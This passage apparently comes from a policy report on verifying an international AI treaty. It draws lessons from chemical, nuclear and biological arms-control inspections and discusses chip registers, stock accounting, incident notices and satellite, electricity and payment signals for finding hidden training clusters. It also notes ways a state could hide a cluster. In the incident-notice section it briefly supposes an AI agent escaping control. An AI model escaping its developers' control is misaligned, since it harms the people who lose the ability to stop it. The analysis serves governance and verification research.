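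Barzah better illustrates a third fear, that inspectors might find nothing. OPCW teams had inspected the centre twice in 2017 under a separate council decision and had seen nothing that broke the Convention. Those results didn't clear the centre, because Syria had 38 days' warning of the first visit and the team did not see every area. But another inspection that found nothing would have helped President Assad and his ally Russia discredit the accusation. Chlorine, the chemical used in most of the Syrian attacks, also has many lawful uses, so finding even a large stock of it might not have settled the question. A state that suspected a forbidden run at a declared data centre would face the same difficulty.

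Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that challenge inspections go unused because states do not demand them when a great power protects the suspect. The voting rule was meant to prevent such protection, and it probably would have worked in Syria's case. Russia had one vote, and Greengarden counts twelve council members that had supported the 2018 air strikes, which is enough to keep a request from being blocked. Russia's support would have mattered more after the vote, because Assad could have shut the inspectors out and Russia could have vetoed any punishment in the UN Security Council. Governments that expected this would have seen little point in requesting an inspection.

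The Director-General's explanation is that members preferred other methods to challenge inspections. They have asked for improvised missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain, which the Director-General says suited the circumstances better than procedures from a different political era. This is at least partly an explanation after the fact, because the missions were flexible but most needed an invitation from the country concerned. Syria had a wider duty, because a 2013 Security Council resolution required it to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site, as Greengarden notes. But such an order, unlike a challenge inspection, needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council.

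Disuse has also left many members unprepared to receive inspectors. By May 2025, 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the Secretariat which radio frequencies a team could use, though the Convention requires both. Money is now a more urgent problem, because the OPCW cannot use its right to inspect if it cannot pay to send a team. In late 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, warned that the OPCW might have to suspend its activities on 1 January 2027, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027*. Several members were behind on their dues, and the United States alone owed about $17 million for the year.

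### What the OPCW did in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus that killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's count. President Obama had threatened air strikes, and Russia pressed Assad to join in order to avert them. Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. By then there were new reports of attacks, mostly with chlorine.

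The Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but it was not allowed to say who. Its staff interviewed witnesses and casualties, tested samples and visited sites when the fighting permitted. It studied more than 70 incidents and found that a chemical attack had happened, or probably had, in about 20 of them. Greengarden thinks the Secretariat created the mission to avoid waiting for Syria, which was both the country under attack and the suspect, to request an investigation of alleged use. A challenge inspection would have gone further in one respect, because an inquiry under Article IX can examine whether a member state used the weapon (International Peace Institute, 2017).

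In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the **Joint Investigative Mechanism** to fill this gap. Its UN and OPCW investigators were to identify who was responsible for attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State for two attacks with mustard agent. In October 2017 it also blamed the government for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Impurities in the sarin matched the chemicals that Syria had handed over for destruction, which was strong evidence that did not depend on witnesses.

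Russia rejected the finding on Khan Shaykhun. It complained that the investigators had never gone to the town and had relied on samples collected by others, and argued that the bomb might have gone off on the ground instead of falling from an aircraft. The complaint about the samples had some merit, since the OPCW normally keeps an unbroken record of who has held a sample. But Russia had vetoed an extension of the team's mandate two days before the report came out, so the report's weaknesses cannot have been its only reason for opposing the team. It vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in November, and the mandate expired.

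In June 2018 the Conference, where no member has a veto, took over by voting 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat itself identify the perpetrators in Syria. The Secretariat's **Investigation and Identification Team** covers attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed but the joint team never reported on. In April 2020 it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. This was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In later reports, the team blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and Islamic State for a mustard attack in 2015.

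Syria and Russia called the identification team illegal, arguing that the Convention lets the OPCW establish facts but that only the Security Council can assign blame. They also disputed the facts, most of all about Douma, where 43 people died. The Fact-Finding Mission did not get into the town until almost a week after it reached Syria. In 2019 someone leaked an OPCW engineer's assessment that the gas cylinders had probably been placed by hand. The identification team later rejected that theory, concluding in 2023 that a helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The leak still gave Russia an argument from the OPCW's own staff, and a state accused of violating an AI treaty could use dissent among inspectors in the same way.

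The findings led members to suspend Syria's voting rights in April 2021, after it had ignored a council demand to declare what it still held (FDD, 2025). But Syria changed course only when Assad fell in December 2024. OPCW teams had visited nine sites by June 2025, and in January 2026 they went to a military base to examine undeclared items (OPCW, 2026). On 15 June 2026 the new authorities corrected the original declaration, adding facilities, materials and munitions that Assad's government had left out. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, points out that this confirmed the Secretariat's long-standing view that the declaration was incomplete. The group also argues that the OPCW restored Syria's rights before Syria had met all the conditions.

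The team's mandate covers only Syria, so members argue again about who may assign blame in every new conflict. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report concluding that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield. The Secretariat confirmed that the report's methods met its standards. Britain then asked other members to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

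### The nuclear-test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It will take effect only when all 44 countries it lists as having nuclear technology have ratified it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. A provisional organisation in Vienna has nonetheless built most of the treaty's network of 337 stations and laboratories. Some stations detect tremors, underwater sound or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

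Every member of the nuclear-test treaty can get the monitoring network's data, so a small country doesn't have to trust what a great power reports from its own satellites and seismometers, as the IAEA's Board had to trust American pictures of Yongbyon. The treaty's staff in Vienna analyse the signals and publish lists of events, but governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

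Shared measurements can also clear a country of suspicion. In August 1997, American officials suspected Russia of a nuclear test after a small tremor near its Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists compared records from several countries and placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. US intelligence agencies later accepted that it was not a nuclear test.

If the treaty were in force, a member could ask for an on-site inspection using data from the network, from its own national technical means, or both. Inspectors would search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for aftershocks, signs of digging and radioactive gases seeping from the ground. The inspected state could use managed access but could not refuse the inspection. Teams have practised these inspections in large exercises, including one in Jordan in 2014.

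Unlike a challenge inspection, a test-ban inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members, so an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. An earlier draft had required only a simple majority, but China wanted two-thirds, and the negotiators settled on 30. This is a demanding threshold for a vote that would only start an investigation. The IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 with the votes of 17 of its 35 members, and Iran in 2025 with 19, both after long investigations. Neither vote would have passed if the Board had needed the same proportion as the test-ban council.

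Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an AI treaty to copy the nuclear-test monitoring network, with a steady flow of data about electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This would address the main reason challenge inspections have gone unused. But the comparison with nuclear tests is weak, because a state can't stop the shock from an underground explosion from travelling through rock into other countries, while most of the data in their proposal would have to come from the suspected state or its companies.

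### The biological weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectorate and no routine declarations that anyone checks. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a huge secret weapons programme, which defectors later revealed. Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the text in 2001, arguing that it would put government and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats.

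Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are left with Article V, under which they promise to consult one another about problems, and Article VI, which lets a member take a complaint to the Security Council. Any member can call a formal meeting under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, claiming that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects over the island. A dozen governments sent in their views, and the chair reported that the meeting could not establish a link between the flight and the insects.

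In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia used both articles. It alleged that the United States was funding military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that these were ordinary public health laboratories, which American money had helped to make safer. The treaty's members discussed the matter in Geneva in August and September but reached no consensus. Russia then lodged the first complaint ever made under Article VI and proposed that a commission of all 15 Security Council members investigate.

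On 2 November only China joined Russia in voting for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Few governments seem to have found the evidence convincing, so the result may well have been right. But each of the three opponents can veto a resolution, and the United States was one of the accused. It could have blocked the investigation even if Russia's evidence had been excellent, and Russia could block an investigation of any complaint against itself. An AI treaty that sent suspected violations straight to the Security Council would give the same protection to the United States and China, the states most able to carry out a secret training run.

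The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate the alleged use of biological or chemical weapons when a member state asks. A UN team with this mandate confirmed the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus. The mandate covers only use, so it would not apply to a laboratory secretly making a weapon that had not yet been used.

The four systems compare as follows.

| System | Who can trigger an inquiry | Who can stop it | Who inspects | Used? |
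|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The Agency | The inspected state, by refusing access; the Board can only press it and report it | IAEA staff | Rarely: Romania accepted in 1992, North Korea refused in 1993 |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member | 31 of 41 council members, within twelve hours | OPCW inspectors | Never |
| Nuclear-test-ban on-site inspection (not in force) | Any member | 22 of 51 council members, by not voting in favour | The treaty organisation's inspectors | Only in exercises |
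| Biological weapons consultation (Article V) | Any member | No formal veto, but the meeting works by consensus | Nobody | Cuba in 1997, Russia in 2022; both inconclusive |
| Biological weapons complaint (Article VI) | Any member | Any permanent member of the Security Council, or seven of the 15 members by not voting in favour | Whomever the Security Council appoints | Once: Russia in 2022, rejected |

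## What would states have to report?

Inspectors caught North Korea in 1992 because their samples contradicted its own declaration. Without that declaration, the samples would have shown only that North Korea had used its plutonium plant.

Declarations under an AI treaty would give governments a record to check their observations against. Suppose a satellite photographs a large building with a row of cooling towers. Other governments could check whether the building is on the host state's declared list of data centres and, if it isn't, send a clarification request about that address. Without declarations, they could only guess what is inside.

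### The reports

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Seven include a registry of where chips are, six would track chip production, and five would require reports on how people use computing power. States would bring most existing chips into the system by declaring them when they join.

The MIRI draft (Scher et al.) leaves many details to annexes that negotiators would write later, so the timetable below is only an illustration. It borrows from nuclear safeguards, under which a state reports each month's changes in its stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the month's end. Companies would supply most of the data, but the state would file the reports and be responsible for mistakes.

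| Report | Who supplies the data | How often | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks, with type, serial number, owner, operator and location | Owners and data-centre operators | On joining, then yearly | Count chips on site; compare with sellers' records |
| Chip production | Chip factories and packaging plants | Monthly | Count output at the plant; compare with purchases of memory |
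| Chip transfers | Seller and buyer, each through its own state | Before shipping and on arrival | Match the two reports |
| Sites and their power capacity | Data-centre operators | On joining, and before any expansion | Satellite images; electricity records |
| Planned training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Developers | Before each run | Compare with the chips at the site |
| Completed training runs | Developers | Within 30 days | Compare with logs and available chip time |
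| Losses, thefts and scrapped chips | Owners | Losses within days; scrap before destruction | Investigate losses; watch the destruction |

Several of these reports can be checked against one another. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so declaring that many chips at a site with a 40-megawatt electricity supply would call for an explanation, though the operator may simply be planning to expand.

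Reports on training runs would have to describe the developer's methods as well as the total FLOP, because the MIRI draft restricts runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues also count a large search for the best training settings as a training run. A company that trained fifty versions of a model in such a search would have to report the whole search, not just the version it kept.

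Inspectors could compare these reports with the total work a site's chips can do. On 10,000 H100s, a banned run of 10^24 FLOP would use about a tenth of a month's capacity, and a post-training run at the 10^23 FLOP ceiling would use about a hundredth. If the operator can account for 95% of the chips' time that month, the unexplained 5% is too little for the larger run but enough for five of the smaller ones.

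Transfer reports are useful because two governments record the same shipment, so the records can be compared. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but customs records often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. If both governments had reported serial numbers, an inspectorate could have asked about particular servers.

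The United States has already pushed for something similar to enforce its own export controls. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia planned to tighten its rules in response. This was pressure from one government on another, and it gave Malaysia no right to request the locations of the United States' own chips.

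### Accounting for chips

In material accounting, nuclear inspectors take the last verified stock, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out, and compare the result with a new physical count. They call any difference "material unaccounted for". A difference doesn't prove theft, because nobody can measure a plant's plutonium exactly while it is moving through the pipes as a liquid. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

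In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant was short 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of all the plant had separated in 25 years of operation. Japan later attributed most of the shortfall to waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates.

The same sum works for a country's AI chips:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified scrap

gap = expected stock − counted stock

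A hypothetical country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, all H100s for simplicity. It makes 50,000, imports 400,000, exports 30,000 and scraps 20,000 in front of inspectors, so it should end the year with 1,400,000. The inspectors count 1,380,000, which leaves 20,000 missing. At 2025 prices, the missing chips would have cost about $625 million, and together they could finish a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half.

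Whether the gap means anything depends on how good the counting is. Suppose the inspectors count some racks, estimate the rest, and are typically wrong by 1%. That is 10,000 chips for the opening stock and 13,800 for the closing count. Suppose the import figures are also typically wrong by 1%, or 4,000 chips, and the smaller entries are exact. If the three errors are independent, they combine like this:

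typical error in the gap = √(10,000² + 4,000² + 13,800²) ≈ 17,500 chips

A gap of 20,000 is barely larger than the typical error. An honest country would show a shortfall at least that big about one year in eight, so the inspectors should ask for better records before anyone makes an accusation.

Now suppose the country keeps a register of serial numbers, and each of the three figures is typically wrong by only 0.1%. The typical error in the gap falls to about 1,750 chips, so chance can no longer explain a gap of 20,000. There may still be an innocent explanation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, notes that chips may not be installed until some time after delivery. A shipment waiting in a warehouse would produce this kind of gap, but the country could clear itself by showing inspectors the chips.

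A register also makes checking easier. Inspectors can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see each chip. If 20,000 of the 1.4 million registered chips are missing, about 210 picks give a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. But a patient cheater needs only about 240 chips, and inspectors would have to check about 17,500 serial numbers for the same chance of detecting a loss that small.

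Repeated cheating is easier to catch, even with poor counting. If the country diverted 20,000 chips a year for four years while its stock stayed near 1.4 million, the total gap would reach 80,000. With the 1% errors, the typical error in that total would rise only to about 19,000. Each closing count is also the next year's opening stock, so the errors in the counts between the first and the last cancel out. The accounts would expose the diversion, but years after the first diverted chips could have been used to finish a banned run.

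These checks cannot detect chips that the country left out of its first declaration. If it had 1,020,000 chips at the start and declared 1,000,000, the hidden 20,000 would be missing from both the expected stock and the count, so the accounts would still balance every year. The opening stock is therefore both the most important number in the system and the hardest to check.

### How many chips can anyone trace today?

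No state has declared its national stock of AI chips under a treaty, so the best public figures are estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the companies, and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners.

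These figures are probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and a quarter of 20.2 million is 5.05 million. The difference matters for a register because one new chip can do the work of several H100s.

Calling the chips "traced" also overstates the evidence, because Epoch works mostly from chip companies' revenue, analysts' estimates and media reports, and doesn't follow individual chips. Its *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not which country they are in. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, or about 3 million. An inspectorate would need to know which buildings to visit.

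Most of the 3.36 million chips in the mixed group are probably in ordinary use. For this group, Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own chips, research laboratories, and government-supported projects. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is uncertain because the number of traced chips is an estimate. Most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span roughly a factor of two, so the invented country's 20,000 missing chips would fall well within the margin of error.

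Even careful record-keepers make large mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch found in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the mixed group, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A state that found a similar error in its own declaration would want a way to correct it without admitting to a violation.

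Smuggling makes it still harder to estimate a country's opening stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Under a treaty, China would have to declare these chips, but many of their owners broke foreign export rules to get them and may have hidden them from their own government. An amnesty for chips that owners declare by a deadline would probably improve the first inventory, though the United States might dislike rewarding smugglers.

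The world total has also grown since Epoch's estimates, which appear to describe the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of updates to November 2026, reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would be around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter alone, a tenth of the 2025 stock. Each month of delay in signing a treaty would leave more chips to find.

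Sellers' records would be the best independent check on a state's first inventory. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the large majority of the world's AI chips, so an inspectorate could learn a lot from five sets of shipping records. Those records often end with the company that builds the servers, which would have to report who bought the servers. Four of the five designers are American, so China might distrust most of the records, and the United States might distrust Huawei's.

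Declarations would have to name operators and large customers as well as owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that never appear in estimates of China's stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would make suppliers identify their customers, just to enforce its existing chip policies.

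### Incident notices

All the reports described so far are compliance reports, which a state files on a schedule even if nothing unusual has happened. A state sends an incident notice to warn other governments that something has gone wrong. Other governments know that a state has broken a rule if it misses a compliance report, but the lack of an incident notice may only mean that there was no incident.

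The channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is for incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

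Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said the two governments would still have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. They would also need technical staff to run the channel and national rules that make companies report incidents to them. Otherwise, a government might learn of an accident from the newspapers. Triolo added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

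Incident notices could still provide evidence of a violation. A state might have to admit that an escaped AI agent came from a model it had never declared. If other governments could use that admission against it, the state would have a strong reason to keep quiet while the agent did more damage. In nuclear law, a 1986 convention adopted after the Chernobyl disaster requires states to give early warning of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, while separate safeguards agreements deal with missing material. An AI treaty could make a similar separation by promising that a prompt notice would not in itself count as a breach, while leaving inspectors free to investigate the undeclared model.

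### What companies already tell regulators

Some laws already require AI companies to report part of this information. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also report serious incidents and keep records of the computation used, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

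California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

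These laws would provide little of what the MIRI draft needs. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would break the draft's ban, yet it falls below the thresholds in all three laws. None of them requires a national inventory of chips. The EU's law also exempts models built solely for military or national security purposes, and a government would probably claim that exemption for a secret project.

The companies' reports also go to regulators who have no general duty to share them with foreign governments. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though the state may pass them to the federal government. The EU can share confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under agreements that protect it. A treaty would have to require each state to collect the data, combine it and send it to the inspectorate in its own name.

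Nuclear safeguards already work this way. Every state with a standard safeguards agreement must run a national accounting system, and nuclear plants report to it. In the EU, they report to the European Commission, which passes their accounts to the IAEA and uses its own inspectors to check them.

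## What signs would a hidden training run leave, and who would see them?

If a state leaves 20,000 chips out of its first inventory, its accounts can still balance every year, so other governments would need another way to learn about them. A working cluster needs a building, electricity, cooling, money and staff, and each leaves traces that somebody might notice. The sizes in the last column of this table are rough and assume the owner isn't trying to hide the cluster.

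| Source | What it shows | Who holds it | Usual false alarms | Where it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Buildings, cooling equipment, construction | States; companies that sell to anyone, including an inspectorate | Factories, ordinary data centres | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Thermal images | Heat from roofs and cooling equipment | States and a few companies | Any plant that runs day and night | Unknown |
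| Electricity records | A large, constant load | Utilities and the host state | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, hospitals | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Chip sales and customs data | Chips that nobody has declared | Chip companies, resellers, customs offices | Re-exports, stock in warehouses | A few hundred chips |
| Payments | Purchases of chips, land and equipment | Banks and financial regulators | Ordinary investment in data centres | A few million dollars |
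| Hiring | Researchers who drop out of sight | Employers, colleagues, states | Career changes, retirement | Teams of a few people |
| Signals intelligence | Messages and network traffic | A few states | Talk about lawful projects | Depends on secrecy more than size |
| Insiders | What the chips are for | Individual workers | Grudges, misunderstandings | Projects that few people know about |

### Why hidden chips are the hardest to control

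In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three problems. Governments have to stop monitored sites from doing banned work, which the paper calls preventing escape from the control regime. They also have to make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site (preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition) and find the chips that already exist outside the system (detecting hidden capacity).

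Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs, so Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size each method of control fails. They think monitored sites stay controllable at any size, because inspectors watch each chip and could cut power to the whole building as a last resort. New chips are also controllable, because governments could halt production if necessary. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments have no such fallback for hidden chips, because they can't switch off a site they haven't found. Smaller sites are also easier to mistake for ordinary buildings, since they look more like them and there are more buildings of similar size.

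If governments tracked new chips perfectly, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty took effect. Perfect tracking is a large assumption, and the paper leaves out legal obstacles and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The eight proposals it compares contain 15 kinds of measure for controlling monitored sites and only eight for finding hidden ones. Progress on searching may be harder, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on it.

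### Satellite images

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts recognise these sites by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but their heat requires rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building surrounded by towers is unusual.

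A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units of the kind that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

The 10 MW figure is based on a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, the program's true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public.

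The estimate also assumes that the owner doesn't disguise the site. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Article X of the MIRI draft forbids deliberate concealment from national technical means (a state's own remote tools for watching others), so building a roof to hide cooling towers would be a breach. The roof's purpose could be hard to prove, because operators in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates sometimes put electrical substations indoors to protect them from the heat.

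Even if the estimate is right, the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find is about 600 times the size of the smallest one that a state must declare under MIRI's rules. At 40% utilisation, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. The gap would matter less under a treaty with a higher ceiling. Two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP, which the same cluster would need about eight years to reach.

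The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, concludes that analysts may be unable to find even these from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Clymer's result is compatible with this, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. Clymer's perfect score above 10 MW measures how many data centres the program caught, but not how many factories it would wrongly flag. If a country had 100,000 buildings of a plausible size and a program wrongly flagged 1% of those that are not data centres, inspectors would have about 1,000 false leads to rule out.

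Even a photograph correctly identified as showing a data centre can lead to a false alarm, because the site may not be used for AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres goes to work other than AI. Photographs can't show what kind of chips are inside.

Satellites are much better at following a site whose location is already known. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, though the company had applied for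 permits for only 15. An inspectorate could check declared building plans in the same way, but it would learn less about the amount of computing inside. Estimates of Colossus's power use, based on its visible cooling equipment, range from 200 to 500 MW, a difference that would be enough to run about 300,000 H100s.

Thermal images could show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature barely changes through the day, because the chips never stop running. A bakery or chemical plant that works around the clock might look similar. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can pick out details of about 3.5 metres, but the Federation leaves testing such images on data centres to future research. Sensors that detect vibrations from pumps and fans may help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be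 close by, so they are of little use for searching.

Anyone can buy satellite photographs, for a few hundred to several thousand dollars each, so a small country could check a claim made by a great power. Private analysts already do similar work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation finds data centres through news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then examines permits and company documents. But most owners of these sites are not hiding them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

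### The dispute over electricity

AI chips in constant use draw about the same power at night as during the day, unlike most offices and shops. Utilities have the records, so an inspectorate would usually need the host state's help to see them.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that the records would reveal much. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A state could put the chips in an existing data centre, since about 500 worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity. It could also generate its own electricity away from the public grid, as the American military does on warships whose reactors produce tens to hundreds of megawatts.

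Koopmanschap and Barten agree that electricity use alone won't identify an AI site. A utility can see a constant load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar loads. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 MW. At 1 MW, large hospitals and cold stores look similar to an AI site. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers.

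They still want to use electricity records to supplement satellite images. If satellites flagged 1,000 buildings and 5% of them had a constant load of the right size, the records would cut the list to 50 for inspectors or intelligence agencies to examine more closely. Scher and Thiergart's objection applies less to shortening a list this way than to using electricity records to start a search. But a state careful enough to disguise its cooling towers would probably hide its power supply too, and both checks would then miss the site.

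Both checks also get weaker as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska had about 199,000 H100-equivalents and used 237 MW in September 2026. Epoch expects it to have 904,000 and use 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Each megawatt would then support about 2,300 H100-equivalents, up from 840. A site that stayed just below 10 MW could then finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 30 hours, instead of three and a half days at the 2026 rate.

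Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips and looking for buildings, but they favour tracking chips and expect chip records to be more reliable. A treaty would restrict the chips themselves, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Searching for buildings would also lead inspectors to many data centres that have no AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks. Finding chips hidden before tracking began would still require the search that Koopmanschap and Barten consider hardest.

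### Purchases, payments and staff

Chip makers, resellers and customs offices could notice shipments to a buyer not listed in any declaration. Suppliers of other equipment may know about a site too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using these suppliers' public statements and private documents, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. A company that sold a large cooling system for a supposed warehouse might remember the order. Ordinary data centres buy similar equipment, so a purchase is usually only a reason to ask where the equipment went.

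Payments could reveal a project before any building exists. At the 2025 price used by the MIRI drafters, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million. Banks already report suspicious transfers to their governments, and those governments could look for payments that pass through unexplained companies. This would work better against a private group than against a government, which can pay for chips from a secret military budget. A small illegal cluster would need only a few million dollars, which would be easy to overlook among the hundreds of billions that companies are spending on lawful data centres.

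AI researchers who suddenly stop publishing and change their public profiles might attract attention, as nuclear scientists did in 1942. That year the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

Scher and colleagues think states could keep track of many of the key people in AI development. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' reports on their models and estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Article IX of their draft would let the inspectorate monitor the jobs of people who used to do restricted research, and let the United States and China interview them. The treaty would cause some false alarms, because it would put many researchers out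 of work, and some would move to other fields or retire. A centre established in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs offers a model. If the inspectorate helped researchers find new work, it would also know where they had gone.

### Intercepted messages

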